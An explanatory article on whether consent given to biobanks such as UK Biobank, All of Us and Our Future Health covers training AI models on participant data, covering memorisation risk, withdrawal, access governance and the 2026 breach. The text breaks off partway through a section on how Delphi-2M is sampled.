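# Training foundation models on biobank and research-cohort data

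## Background: research cohorts, consent and trained models

A biobank is an institution's store of human samples and linked data for medical research. The people who gave the samples form a cohort, a broader term for any group that researchers study over time. Abdel-Azim and Lin (2026), in *HELICS*, count more than 500,000 participants each in UK Biobank and Finland's FinnGen, over 849,000 in the American All of Us programme and more than a million in the US Million Veteran Program. Researchers have long used such collections to look for statistical links between a gene variant or a habit and a disease. They now also use them to train foundation models, which are large models trained first on broad data and then adapted to many tasks.

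A training run produces a file of numbers, the model weights (also called parameters). Anyone who holds the file can copy it, and it keeps working after the researchers delete the data. Sometimes it retains details of individual records. Many participants signed up before such models existed, and the committees and contracts that govern access to their data were designed for research whose output was published tables. People disagree about whether those arrangements cover model training.

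### From the clinic to the training run

Joan is an invented participant, but the procedures are UK Biobank's. In 2008, aged 54, she visits one of the 22 assessment centres, where, according to UK Biobank, volunteers spent two to three hours. Reception staff log her arrival under a nine-digit number. She then answers a series of consent statements on a screen and signs on an electronic pad, in the sequence set out in UK Biobank's *Order of Data Collection* (2011). Next, she completes a touchscreen questionnaire, has an interview with a nurse and undergoes measurements such as grip strength and lung function. She also gives blood, urine and saliva samples.

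By signing, Joan gives broad consent rather than agreeing to a named study. *From Donor to Discovery and Diagnosis* (2026), a review of biobanking guidelines, defines broad consent as consent to "a defined scope of future research under specified governance". According to UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026), participants agreed to health-related research in the public interest, by academic or commercial researchers anywhere in the world, and to the use of their medical records to follow their health. The terms are deliberately vague because, as Nogel (2026) observes in *Rethinking broad consent in the age of genomic AI*, nobody can specify at enrolment the precise aims of all future studies. What the consent covers depends on the wording of the form, which differs between cohorts.

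Over the next decade, Joan's linked records add type 2 diabetes at 58 and a heart attack at 65. Her entry is participant-level data, meaning a record for one person rather than a total or an average. UK Biobank de-identifies the entry before any researcher sees it. Staff withhold her name, address, date of birth and NHS number, as well as the name of the hospital that admitted her and any unedited notes. They also blur her face in any brain scan. A researcher who asks where she lives gets a one-kilometre grid square, or a ten-kilometre one if she lives somewhere remote. These steps can't de-identify her genome, which is unique to her. UK Biobank considers the risk of re-identification small in practice, because an intruder would need a second copy of her sequence with her name on it.

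A research group now applies to UK Biobank with a summary of its plans, and UK Biobank checks that the group's institution has a record of health research and that no sanctions apply. UK Biobank's Access Committee is a data access committee, the body that decides which researchers and projects may use a cohort's data. The institution then signs a data use agreement, the contract that binds approved researchers, which UK Biobank calls a Material Transfer Agreement and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) calls a Data Use Certification. The UK Biobank contract normally lasts three years, forbids the group from passing the data on and requires it to delete the data at the end. The group does not need separate approval from a research ethics committee because UK Biobank's own approval covers it, which makes the access review more important.

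For twelve years, approved groups downloaded UK Biobank's data. Since 2024, nearly all new projects have had to use a secure research environment (also called a trusted research environment or secure data environment), a controlled computing platform where researchers can analyse data but not take it away. Most of these platforms rely on output checking, a review of files before they leave. The checkpoint where this happens is often called an airlock. UK Biobank's platform had no airlock when the charity closed it in April 2026 after a data breach.

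### Predicting the next diagnosis

Suppose the group wants to train a model like Delphi-2M, which Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) describe in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*. They trained it on the records of 402,799 UK Biobank participants, four-fifths of the cohort, so if Joan were real, her records would probably have been among them.

Delphi-2M works like the language models behind chatbots, with diagnoses in place of words. Joan's history becomes a list of codes, each paired with her age in days. The list starts with her sex at birth, followed by E11 for the diabetes and I21 for the heart attack, and it also has entries for her weight, smoking and drinking. It contains no genetic data. Given the list up to some point, the model predicts which of 1,256 diagnoses, or death, comes next, and when.

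For each possible event $i$ the model produces a daily rate $\lambda_i$. The probability that event $j$ comes first is its share of the total:

$$P(j)=\frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda^*}, \qquad \lambda^*=\sum_i \lambda_i$$

The wait until the next event, whichever it is, follows an exponential distribution with rate $\lambda^*$. If the record shows event $j$ after $T$ days, the model incurs a penalty, or loss:

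$$\text{loss} = -\log P(j) - (\log \lambda^* - \lambda^* T)$$

The first term is large when the model gave a low probability to the diagnosis that Joan in fact received. The second is large when it got the timing wrong. (For a sense of scale, a rate of 0.0001 a day for one disease amounts to a chance of about 3.6% over a year.)

Each training step runs the model on a batch of 128 histories, computes the loss and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. Shmatko and colleagues ran 200,000 steps. If each item in a batch is one person's history, training processed 25.6 million histories from about 400,000 people, so each person's history was used more than 60 times on average. The trained model consists of 2.2 million numbers, which would fill less than nine megabytes at the 32-bit precision used in training, small enough to email. The file has no separate record for Joan, but her history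 influenced all the numbers in it.

The team then took the weights to Denmark and applied them, unaltered, to registry data on 1.93 million people. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a person who develops a disease above one who does not; guessing gives 0.5. The AUC averaged 0.67 in Denmark, against 0.69 in a comparable test on UK Biobank participants. This is a strong scientific result, since it suggests that the model learned patterns of disease that hold in another country. It also shows how what a model learns from a cohort can be used in places where the cohort's records never go. Borfitz (2025) reports in *GPT Model Could Serve as ‘Early Warning System’ of Disease Risk* that other researchers who want the weights must apply through UK Biobank's data access procedures.

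### Predicting DNA

Genomic language models are trained the same way on strings of the four DNA letters A, C, G and T. Some learn to fill in hidden parts of a sequence, and others learn to predict the next letter from the ones before it. Either way, the model assigns a probability to each candidate, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct one. Nemecek, Li and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds in *Quantifying Memorization and Privacy Risks in Genomic Language Models*, from HyenaDNA with 14 million parameters to Evo with 7 billion. Users adapt such models to tasks such as predicting whether a mutation is harmful.

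Abdel-Azim and Lin note that these models are typically trained on reference genomes, the standard sequences that represent a species. Most have therefore not been trained on data from cohort participants. The privacy problem begins when someone fine-tunes a model (continues its training) on participants' sequences.

It also arises with models that learn from individuals from the start. Abdel-Azim and Lin's own model, HELICS, takes in only 604,243 positions at which people commonly differ. Each position holds a 0, 1 or 2, for the number of copies of a given variant that the person carries. The model trained on more than 417,000 UK Biobank genomes, and it learns to turn random noise into new, realistic genomes rather than to predict the next letter. Researchers short of data on a rare disease or an under-represented ancestry could use these genomes as a synthetic cohort. Models of this kind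 are designed to produce output that looks like participant-level data, so it matters a great deal whether any of it is a copy of a real participant's data.

### How this differs from a cohort study

A conventional study begins with a question, such as whether smoking raises the risk of pancreatic cancer. The researchers request the variables they need, estimate the effect and publish a table. After they delete the data, only a few averages remain.

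Delphi-2M predicts more than 1,000 diseases at once and was not trained to answer a question of this sort. Shmatko and colleagues suggest uses ranging from screening programmes to informing "healthcare providers, insurers and policymakers". A committee can approve the training project without considering each of these uses. The researchers can also keep the model after their permission to use the data ends. The contract obliges the group to delete Joan's record, but UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* treats the weights as the researcher's property, on condition that UK Biobank gets a copy. If Joan withdraws from the study, UK Biobank can stop supplying her data, but weights already trained on her record won't change unless someone retrains the model without it.

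In its first years, UK Biobank released specific datasets for questions that researchers had fixed in advance. From 2016–17, when genotype data arrived, it also accepted "hypothesis-generating" projects, which explore the data without a fixed question. Open-ended research on the cohort began most of a decade before Delphi-2M. Published statistics also outlast the data, as trained models do. A trained model differs from these statistics because it may hold far more about individuals than a table does, in a form nobody can read.

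### The Five Safes

Most custodians of sensitive data in the UK, including UK Biobank, describe their safeguards in terms of the Five Safes. *The Five Safes as a Privacy Context* (Bailie and Gong, 2025) traces the framework to 2003, when the Office for National Statistics wanted to let researchers work on its confidential records. The table paraphrases the Five Safes website's question for each element and adds the measures that UK Biobank lists under it.

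| Element | Question | UK Biobank's measure |
|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this an appropriate, lawful and ethical use? | Approves only health research in the public interest |
| Safe people | Will these users behave properly? | Vets all researchers |
| Safe data | Could the data themselves expose someone? | De-identifies records before release |
| Safe settings | Does the facility limit misuse and mistakes? | Imposes security terms by contract |
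| Safe outputs | Do the results give anyone away? | Reviews researchers' publications |

Bailie and Gong stress that a custodian can relax one element if it tightens another. Secure research environments depend on this flexibility. They offer very detailed records, which score badly on "safe data", because vetted people use the records on a locked platform and a checker inspects everything that leaves it.

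That last element, safe outputs, is hard to apply to a trained model. Jefferson, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Disclosure Control of Machine Learning Models from Trusted Research Environments (TRE)* that output checkers were trained on tables and graphs. A checker can see that a table cell describes a single patient, but nobody can spot this by looking at a file of model weights, so finding nothing disclosive there is no evidence that the model is safe. The secure environment at the University of Dundee has therefore changed its approach. Under HIC's *Guidance on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models in our TRE*, staff now estimate the risk that a model contains individual records, partly by attacking it themselves, instead of looking for definite proof that it does.

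Trained models also weaken safe projects and safe settings, since a reusable model can serve purposes outside the approved project and a locked platform cannot protect a file that has left it. But the weakness in output checking seems the most serious, because the custodian relied on that check when it let researchers see the detailed records. Some critics distrust the whole framework. *Not fit for Purpose* (2020) argues that it creates false confidence and lacks the rigour of security engineering and cryptography. This criticism holds for trained models, because the framework sets "safe outputs" as a goal but provides no test for whether a set of weights meets it.

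### What could leak, and from what

De-identified data are participant-level records without names or other direct identifiers. They may still be traceable to a person, and may still be personal data in law. Anonymous data cannot reasonably be traced to a person, and data protection law does not apply to them. People often confuse the two. Borfitz calls Delphi-2M's training data "anonymized", but UK Biobank describes the records it releases as pseudonymised, which makes them de-identified rather than anonymous.

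Nemecek and colleagues cite research in which a few hundred genetic variants, checked against consumer genealogy databases, were enough to single out most people. As UK Biobank points out, an intruder needs a named sequence to compare with a participant's. But a cousin's sequence may be enough, and genealogy sites hold many named sequences. A participant cannot change their genome after a leak, and their children share half of it.

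A trained model can memorise details of particular training records, and an attacker can exploit this in two ways. In membership inference, the attacker already has a person's record and uses the model's behaviour to infer whether it was in the training data, since models tend to make more confident predictions on examples they were trained on. If the model was trained on a general cohort, this reveals little more than that the person took part, but if it was trained only on people with one psychiatric diagnosis, it reveals the diagnosis. In training-data extraction, the attacker starts without the record and tries to get the model to output all or part of it, which may fail even if the model is vulnerable to membership inference.

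Informed people disagree about how likely trained models are to expose participants. Tomas Fitzgerald, one of Delphi-2M's developers, told Borfitz that it was "difficult to imagine" individuals being identified through the derived data. UK Biobank's Oversight Committee, writing about AI models in general, saw "a reasonable prospect" that users could prompt a model to reproduce the participant-level data it was trained on. Both may be right, because models differ widely in size and training.

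The questions for any particular model are whether the consent covered the use, whether anyone with authority reviewed it, and whether the model's weights still count as participants' data. Joan's agreement to health research extends fairly naturally to a model that predicts disease, but much less naturally to an insurer's later use of that model. A committee can approve a project without knowing that it will produce a model, or where the model file will go. If the weights count as participants' data, the access rules and the duty to delete apply wherever the file is held. Otherwise, its holder may be free to publish it. Whether the weights count as data is the hardest question to settle by inspection because, as *Regulating genome language models* observes, it is difficult to audit what genetic information they contain.

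## What cohort participants agreed to, and whether it covers model training

Participants agreed to seven statements in UK Biobank's *Consent Form* (2006) before signing an electronic pad. The statement most relevant to model training lets UK Biobank store their medical records and other information and use them "for health-related research purposes (even after my incapacity or death)". A similar statement covers their samples. The form does not specify how researchers will analyse the data or samples.

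Volunteers got more detail from leaflets. The table compares UK Biobank's *Information Leaflet* (2010), from the final year of recruitment, with two later documents. These are the consent form that the All of Us Research Program (2020) began using that April, and the information sheet of Our Future Health (2023), a British programme that plans to recruit up to five million adults.

| | UK Biobank | All of Us | Our Future Health |
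|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Health-related research | Research on "nearly any topic" | Health research for the public good |
| Companies | Yes, for example those looking for new treatments | Yes, for example drug companies | Yes, including companies that fund the programme |
| Researchers abroad | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Limits of full withdrawal | Cannot undo analyses already done | Cannot recover data that researchers already have | Cannot undo research already done |

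UK Biobank has broadened its wording on companies since Joan joined. The 2010 leaflet gave the example of "commercial companies looking for new treatments", and UK Biobank's *Further Information Leaflet* (2009) referred to "pharmaceutical and other health-based companies". Today UK Biobank tells participants that approved researchers can come from academic, charity, government or commercial organisations. A general AI developer easily fits this description but barely fits the older ones. People read the old examples before they signed, although the leaflet introduced them with "could include", so they were not a limit.

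The All of Us form is the broadest of the three. It states twice that some research methods "may not even be invented yet". Both statements are about studying samples and DNA, and the nearby example is whole genome sequencing, so a reader in 2020 would probably have pictured a new laboratory technique rather than model training. But the form also describes researchers "looking for patterns" in the data, which is a fair lay description of training a model.

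Our Future Health gave the firmest assurance about where data would go. Researchers can never download de-identified data from its secure platform, although partner organisations with their own accredited platforms may hold a copy. *How we make data available for research* states that only research results may leave these platforms, but it does not specify whether model weights count as results or as the data in another form.

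Under Estonia's Human Genes Research Act, as published in the state gazette Riigi Teataja, the University of Tartu runs the national Gene Bank to promote genetic research, collect health and genetic information about the population, and use the results to improve public health. About 52,000 people had joined by 2015, all under a broad consent. The government then paid to recruit another 150,000, who could sign the consent form online. On any ordinary reading, training a genomic model would count as promoting genetic research, but the purposes in the Act don't settle what a company may do with the model later.

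The UK Biobank documents don't mention AI, which is unsurprising given their age. The omission is harder to excuse in Our Future Health's sheet, which appeared almost a year after ChatGPT. By May 2026, Our Future Health's *Release 14* (2026) covered 2,022,814 participants. Naming AI in a consent form isn't difficult, and Rutgers' *AI in Human Subjects Research* (2025) suggests wording for studies that develop, improve or use it.

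### The case that consent reaches training

Broad consent covers a purpose and a set of rules rather than a list of methods. In 2009 UK Biobank told volunteers that it was "impossible to predict all of the uses" of their samples over the coming decades, and that they could not agree to some types of research and refuse others. Its consent form does not mention logistic regression either, and nobody thinks that researchers need fresh consent to use it. If the purpose is health research and the Access Committee has approved the project, the choice of algorithm should make no difference.

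Delphi-2M fits this argument very well. With $P(j)$ written out as a ratio of daily rates, the two terms of its loss add up to

$$-\log\frac{\lambda_j}{\lambda^*}-\log\lambda^*+\lambda^*T=\lambda^*T-\log\lambda_j$$

The right-hand side is the negative log-likelihood of an exponential survival model with competing risks, a standard tool of epidemiology. In a conventional study, each rate would depend on a handful of coefficients, perhaps one for age and one for smoking, and the software would choose the coefficients that make this quantity as small as possible over the whole cohort. Delphi-2M has millions of parameters in place of the handful, and its training reduces the same quantity. So "training is a form of statistical analysis" is literally true here. (The extra parameters do matter for privacy, because a model with a few coefficients has no room to store anybody's record.)

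A more general defence of broad consent is also available: an adult who agrees knowing that the future uses are unknown has made a real choice, and it would be rather paternalistic to rule that choice out. In *Should donors be allowed to give broad consent to future biobank research?*, Hansson and colleagues (2006) accepted broad consent provided that the biobank handles personal information safely, donors can withdraw, and an ethics review board approves new studies.

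Model training only partly meets these conditions. Data can be handled safely while the model stays on a secure platform. Withdrawal works poorly once training is over. Most UK Biobank projects have no ethics review of their own and rely on the charity's general approval. The classic argument for broad consent therefore supports training under somewhat stronger governance than UK Biobank had when researchers trained Delphi-2M.

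The All of Us Research Program's *Glossary* (2026) has since defined research to include methods development and exploratory work, which covers most model-building. The definition also includes "education, and training", but that surely means training people. A definition written for researchers in 2026 cannot broaden what a participant signed in 2020, but "nearly any topic" was already broad enough to cover the same work.

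### The case that it does not

A critic can accept all of this about the arithmetic and still object to what the training produces, which is a lasting, general-purpose tool.

These agreements already allow for lasting products. UK Biobank's consent form mentions the "commercial development of a new treatment", and the All of Us form says that inventions will belong to the researchers who develop them. But a drug developed using Joan's blood results contains no information about her, whereas a model might. UK Biobank promised in its leaflet to remove identifying details so that information given to researchers "cannot be traced back to you". If somebody can extract Joan's record from a published model and link it to her, UK Biobank has broken that promise, however broad her consent was. If nobody can, the model's persistence is a much weaker objection. Whether this is possible will differ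 between models, so a blanket ruling that consent does or does not cover "AI" would be a mistake.

The All of Us consent form suggests a workable way to decide which models can be released. It describes a public database, which contains only information about groups, and a scientific database of individual-level data, which only approved researchers may use. A published model trained on individual records fits neither database, and if it can reproduce those records, it exposes individual-level data to the public. Under the All of Us Research Program's *Policy Questions*, researchers may train models on participant-level data inside the programme's platform and share them with other approved users there, but may not export them. They may export a model trained only on summary data in which no count falls below 20. NIH rules on genomic data are one reason for this policy, but it also matches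 what participants were told better than unrestricted release would.

Commercial reuse is a harder case. Our Future Health promised never to allow access to data for anything except health research for the public good, and never to provide identifiable data to insurance companies. UK Biobank's leaflet ruled out giving insurers or employers "any individual's information". If an insurer obtained a disease-prediction model trained on these cohorts' data and ran it on its own applicants, it would not have received anyone's record, so neither promise would be literally broken. A participant who had read the promises would still have good reason to feel misled, particularly if she was one of the applicants.

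Insurers have long used the published results of cohort studies, but using a model trained on cohort data is not quite comparable. Insurers charge smokers more partly because epidemiologists followed smokers for decades, and nobody thinks the participants in those studies had to approve the premiums. But a published finding about smoking contains no one's record, and anybody can read it and dispute it. A model produces a separate forecast for each applicant, and its holder may be unable to show how much participant information the weights retain. If the weights retain such information, the restriction to health research should apply to them as it applied to the records. If they don't, participants' consent gives no grounds for controlling the model, and any limits on insurers have to come from insurance law.

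The All of Us Research Program warned people that others could use the data "to support harmful ideas about groups", while UK Biobank's leaflets describe risks only to the individual, such as a breach of confidentiality or discomfort when giving blood. According to BMJ Group's *Protecting health data at UK Biobank*, a team promoting racist pseudoscience was filmed in 2024 claiming to have obtained UK Biobank data, and academics have argued that the consent documents left participants uninformed about risks of this kind.

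Consent does little to protect against group harm. A participant can accept a risk for themselves but not for everyone who shares their ancestry, and if they refuse, researchers will learn much the same thing about the group from other people's records. Members of the Havasupai tribe in Arizona, who gave blood for diabetes research and later found that scientists had used it to study schizophrenia and the tribe's origins, objected to a harm they had suffered as a group. Governance can do more. Anybody may ask the All of Us Resource Access Board to review a project, and the board can require changes or recommend ending the project if it stigmatises a group. But the board has no comparable power over model weights that have left the platform, which is a reason to restrict export even for models that do not memorise any participant's data.

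Whether consent extends to model training is better judged by whether training brings a new kind of risk, one that participants would have wanted to hear about before deciding, than by whether people who enrolled in 2008 could have foreseen it. The objection that they could not have foreseen it would, on its own, also rule out UK Biobank's later sequencing of almost all its participants' whole genomes, which few of them can have expected either.

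Two of the programmes committed to something close to this test. All of Us promises in its form, "We will tell you if we learn anything that might change your decision". Our Future Health told volunteers it would contact them if a new risk emerged. UK Biobank's two leaflets contain no such promise. The possibility that a model could reproduce participants' records looks like such a risk, at least where the model may leave the platform. A programme that made the promise and then let such models leave without telling participants would break it, even if its consent form described "research" broadly enough to include the training.

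Taken together, the consent forms support training models for health research under controlled access fairly well. They give much weaker support for releasing the model weights, and almost none for uses outside health.

### What withdrawal can undo

Participants can withdraw from UK Biobank at three levels, the strictest of which is "No further use". UK Biobank then destroys the participant's samples, as far as it can trace them, stops making their data available to researchers, and keeps their information only for audit. If a research group has not yet assembled its training data, its model will not be trained on that participant's data.

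Our Future Health's *Participant privacy notice* says that the programme prepares a new data release every three months and can remove a person who withdraws only from the next one. It also says that full withdrawal will not remove data from research that "has already started", whereas the 2023 information sheet made an exception only for research *done* before the withdrawal. The difference hardly matters for a study that takes a few months, but a group that keeps retraining and extending one model for ten years can describe all of that work as research that had already started.

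The wording of the documents is hard to apply after a model has been trained, because it was written for analyses that finish. UK Biobank told volunteers that withdrawal would stop their information from contributing to "further analyses" but could not remove it from analyses already done. If Joan's record went into a table about smoking in 2015, that analysis is clearly already done. It is less clear whether a hospital that runs Delphi-2M on a new patient next year is doing a further analysis of her record. One could argue that the analysis ended when the training did and the hospital is only using a result, as it might use the table, or that her record contributes very slightly to every prediction the model makes.

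The first reading is more natural for ordinary use of a finished model. It is less convincing when researchers fine-tune the old weights for a new study, because the All of Us Research Program promised people who withdraw that their data "will not be used for new studies". Starting a new study from weights partly shaped by a withdrawn record comes uncomfortably close to using that record. The people who wrote the form in 2020 probably never considered this case.

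Joan would account for about 0.00025% of the people in Delphi-2M's training data. A model retrained without her would make practically the same predictions, so the researchers would not notice a loss if she withdrew. The risk to Joan is to her privacy, and it depends on how unusual her record is. Diabetes followed by a heart attack is a common history, and a model can learn it from thousands of other people. Memorisation is a greater risk for a participant whose records show two rare diseases and an early death, and for that person's relatives.

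Retraining without that person's record is practical for a model as small as Delphi-2M, especially if the custodian collects a year's withdrawals and removes them all at once. It is much more expensive for a model with billions of parameters, so computer scientists are working on machine unlearning, techniques for removing a record's influence without full retraining. Neither approach changes copies of the model that other people have already downloaded. The All of Us form similarly states that the programme cannot get back data that researchers already have.

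Withdrawing from a cohort also differs from withdrawing consent under data protection law. Our Future Health asks participants for consent as a matter of research ethics, but its legal basis for using their data is its legitimate interest in health research. It may therefore keep de-identified data where erasing them would seriously impair a study.

### Asking again

Withdrawing has so little effect after training that a participant's choice matters most beforehand. Dynamic consent is the best-known way to offer that choice. *Dynamic consent* (Kaye, Whitley, Lund and colleagues, 2015) describes it as an online interface through which participants receive information about research, make choices and change them over time. The CHRIS study in South Tyrol, in northern Italy, has used a similar approach since 2011. If UK Biobank did the same, Joan might get a message explaining that a group wants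 to train a model on hospital records and publish the weights, with buttons for yes and no.

In *Broad consent versus dynamic consent in biobank research*, Steinsbekk, Myskja and Solberg (2013) defended broad consent, the older arrangement. They worried that dynamic consent leaves individuals to judge the ethics of each project alone, when a committee could do so with more time and knowledge. They also thought that frequent contact might lead participants to believe the research was meant to benefit them personally. Both worries are stronger for model training. Few people could tell from a short message whether an architecture is likely to memorise their record, and experts often can't tell without running attacks on the finished model.

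Refusals could also skew the training data. People who distrust medical research would presumably refuse more often, and if they are concentrated in particular communities, the model will have less data from those communities and work less well for them. Our Future Health deliberately recruits Asian, Black and minority ethnic volunteers because earlier studies left them out. A consent system that removed them from the training data would defeat part of that purpose.

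UK Biobank's participants were between 40 and 69 when they joined, so those still alive are now between about 56 and 90. Some have died, and others have lost the capacity to decide. The consent form allows research on the data of both groups to continue, but they can't register a choice, so someone else has to choose a default for them.

These are good reasons not to ask participants about every project, but weaker reasons not to ask them once whether models trained on their records may leave the secure platform, and let them change their answer later. The custodian would need to store only a yes or a no for each person. Researchers could use everyone's records to train models that stay on the platform, and only the records of people who said yes to train models they intend to release. Committees would still judge the science and the risk to groups. Participants would decide the matter on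 which their original agreement is least clear, while a refusal still has an effect.

Asking participants again is more realistic than it would have been a few years ago. In its report on the 2026 breach, UK Biobank acknowledged that it had taken too long to contact participants. It committed to seeking contact details for all of them and setting up a service that can reach everyone on the same day. Estonia offers a precedent for asking again about a particular use. BBMRI-ERIC's *Member State Estonia* describes a bill before the legislature that would let the biobank pass participants' data to the health system for personalised medicine, but only if they opt in.

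### What participants think

Research on attitudes to consent gives some support to broad consent. In *Public Attitudes toward Consent and Data Sharing in Biobank Research*, Sanderson and colleagues (2017) surveyed 13,000 patients of 11 American healthcare systems and randomly assigned each to one of three hypothetical biobanks. The first restricted access to the data and let participants choose which types of research to allow. The second combined broad consent with restricted access, and the third combined broad consent with open sharing. After weighting to match the population, 66% overall said they would take part, and the figure did not differ between the three.

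The survey suggests that the form of consent matters less to people than ethicists tend to assume, but its response rate was about 16% and the biobanks were hypothetical. It is also nearly ten years old and did not ask about trained models. It may be more relevant here that 86% wanted to know what would happen if a researcher misused their information, while only 51% said they would worry about their privacy. People who answer this way want rules against misuse to be enforced, and a custodian can no longer enforce them once a model leaves its platform.

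There is little direct evidence about model training. The project behind Dementias Platform UK's *Safeguarding Patient Privacy in AI Development* (2024) sought the views of members of the public, AI researchers and data providers on developing AI models in secure research environments and releasing them. Such work can identify people's concerns but cannot show what share of a cohort would refuse.

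Staying in UK Biobank is weak evidence that a participant approves of model training. After the breach, UK Biobank wrote to every participant so that they could make an informed decision about staying, and by June 2026 few had asked to leave. But the letter was about stolen records, not model training, and someone who joined 18 years ago may stay because leaving takes effort.

A useful survey would need separate questions about the different activities that "AI" covers. The same person may be glad for a university to train a disease model on a locked platform, uneasy about the university publishing the weights, and firmly against a company selling predictions to insurers. With only a single question about whether respondents support the use of their data for AI research, that person would count as a supporter.

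## UK Biobank's rules for trained models and its 2026 data breach

UK Biobank's participants agreed to health research in general, so the charity decides who may train a model on their records and where the model may go afterwards. It uses an access process designed for downloaded tables and a short AI policy that supplements its contract with researchers. In April 2026, sellers offered participants' records on a Chinese marketplace. The weaknesses that made this possible matter for models as well as for tables.

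### From fixed questions to open-ended projects

UK Biobank developed its access procedures between 2010 and 2012 for studies with a fixed question, which it called "hypothesis-testing" research. A reviewer could ask about any variable that was irrelevant to the question, and later compare the published paper with the application.

Genetics fits this scheme badly because researchers running a genome-wide association study test hundreds of thousands of variants for a link with a disease, with no reason to expect any particular one to matter. According to UK Biobank's Oversight Committee, the arrival of genotype data therefore led the Access Committee to admit "hypothesis-generating" projects from 2016–17.

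Open questions caused few problems in association studies, because those studies still end in a list of variants and effect sizes that anyone can read. A model such as Delphi-2M also starts from an open question, but the model itself can be reused. If the aim is to learn how diseases follow one another, every diagnosis is relevant, so reviewers have no grounds for reducing the data requested. Nearly every later use of the model can also be presented as part of that aim. Reviewers then have to decide based on who the applicants are and whether the work counts as health research in the public interest.

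Applicants must briefly describe any "derived variables" their work will produce, and UK Biobank's AI policy puts model weights in that category, so reviewers get some warning that a model is coming. Ethox, a bioethics centre at Oxford, reviews applications, and the Access Committee refers some of them to UK Biobank's ethics advisers or to a group of participants. When a project ends, staff compare its papers and patents with the approved scope. This would reveal that a group had applied to study diabetes and published on something else, but not that a company was running the group's finished model for a purpose nobody applied for, because the company has no reason to publish and no duty to report to UK Biobank.

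### Earlier disputes over who gets access

UK Biobank had to defend its access decisions several times before the breach. In 2023 The Observer reported that the biobank had shared data with insurance companies. UK Biobank replied that it had supplied only de-identified data, for the kind of health research participants had agreed companies could do. Its recruitment leaflet had ruled out giving insurers "any individual's information", so that defence holds only if the phrase means information about an identifiable person. A volunteer could just as easily have thought it covered one person's de-identified record.

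An insurer that passes the access review may also train a model, and under the AI policy it would own the weights. The policy allows researchers to use a trained model "for their research", which seems to exclude pricing insurance. But an academic group could pass the same model to an insurer on any terms the group thought reasonable, if the model could not reproduce participants' data or something equivalent. The policy does not limit how the insurer could then use the model.

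Access by Chinese institutions caused a larger dispute. BMJ Group notes that intelligence officials voiced concern in 2025, after one in five successful applications came from China. The Guardian reported that MI5, the UK's domestic security service, had warned that Chinese research teams might have to work for intelligence agencies, according to pharmaphorum's *UK Biobank responds to fears over Chinese access to NHS data*. Rory Collins, UK Biobank's chief executive, replied that volunteers had given explicit consent for researchers to study their de-identified data. They had, but their consent doesn't affect whether UK Biobank can enforce its contract abroad, which was the worry. UK Biobank had encouraged these applications with a 2019 meeting in Beijing, attended by senior figures from the Medical Research Council and Wellcome.

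The Guardian reported in October 2024 that a group promoting race science claimed to hold UK Biobank data. UK Biobank rejected the story in *A message to our participants* (2024). It said that none of the people named had ever had approval to use the data, that a specialist search of the internet and dark web had found nothing, and that the group's account mentioned a file type UK Biobank does not use. It also said that one member, Kirkegaard, had claimed to have the data before and then kept trying to obtain them. The privacy campaigners medConfidential were more cautious, telling Digital Health in *UK Biobank refutes claim that ‘race science’ group accessed data* (2024) that they were waiting for more information, and that losing participants' DNA and medical histories would threaten any biobank's existence.

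UK Biobank's denial may well be right, but two of its arguments look weaker since the breach. In April 2026 people without approval accessed the data by borrowing a colleague's login, so the fact that someone wasn't approved is poor evidence that they had no access. The routine internet monitoring UK Biobank pays for also missed all of the Chinese listings. The discrepancy over the file type is better evidence because it bears directly on whether the group had seen the real data.

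In March 2026 The Guardian reported that approved researchers had accidentally published participants' data along with their analysis code. Journals commonly require authors to post their code, and a careless upload can include the data files beside it. Collins (2026) assured participants that UK Biobank had "no evidence of any of you being unwillingly identified". The word "unwillingly" excludes a volunteer whom The Guardian had identified with their cooperation. The Oversight Committee later expressed the same reassurance as a rate of fewer than one in 500,000 over 14 years. This isn't really a measurement, since anyone who quietly identified a participant would have no reason to tell UK Biobank. In BMJ Group's editorial of 14 April, Luc Rocher and Jessica Morley argued that people in such data are often vulnerable to re-identification and that UK Biobank was playing down the exposure.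 The email that revealed the Chinese listings arrived the same day.

### What the AI policy allows

UK Biobank calls the use of AI in research "reasonable (and indeed inevitable)" and asks researchers to follow general standards of safety, transparency, fairness and accountability. It also has more specific rules for anyone who trains a model on participant-level data.

An approved researcher who trains a model on UK Biobank data owns both the model's architecture (the code that defines its structure) and its weights. The researcher may license the architecture freely because it contains nothing learned from participants' data. The researcher must return the weights to UK Biobank as results, and UK Biobank can then supply them to other approved researchers, as it does with any other derived variable.

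The researcher may also share the trained model with third parties, but must first assess whether it could retrieve participant-level data, in whole or in part, generate equivalent data ("actual or synthetic"), or otherwise give users something comparable to working with participants' records. If it could do any of these, UK Biobank treats sharing the model as sharing the records themselves, which the contract forbids. The model's outputs must also respect UK Biobank's minimum numbers for publication. In a public browser of summary statistics, for example, each cell should cover at least 100 participants.

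Separate clauses prohibit researchers from feeding participant-level data into a publicly available generative AI model, directly or indirectly, or letting the data get into one by accident. Posting data on GitHub counts as a breach, because a company could collect the page and train on it. Researchers are also responsible for any public AI tool used to analyse the data, so a researcher who asks a commercial coding assistant to fix a script must make sure the assistant doesn't read the data file too.

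This policy is stricter than its friendly tone suggests. A model fails the test if it can produce realistic synthetic records, even if none matches a real person. The researcher has to consider what the model could produce rather than what it is likely to produce. An ordinary risk calculator, which takes a patient's details and returns a probability, would usually pass. UK Biobank probably intended this, since it describes aggregate or summary outputs as reasonable.

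The test doesn't cover membership inference, though, so a model that cannot produce any record could pass and still reveal who was in its training data.

A larger problem is that the researcher alone decides whether a model passes. The policy does not require any particular test, such as an attack on the finished model, or set a standard of evidence, so two careful groups could reach opposite conclusions about the same model and both comply. Researchers also do not have to send UK Biobank their reasoning before releasing a model.

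### Delphi-2M under the policy

Delphi-2M is a good case to try the clauses on, because it can invent patients as well as predict disease. To continue a history, a researcher draws a random number $u_i$ between 0 and 1 for every possible event $i$ and uses the model's daily rate $\lambda_i$ to convert it into a waiting time:

$$T_i=-\frac{\ln u_i}{\lambda_i}$$

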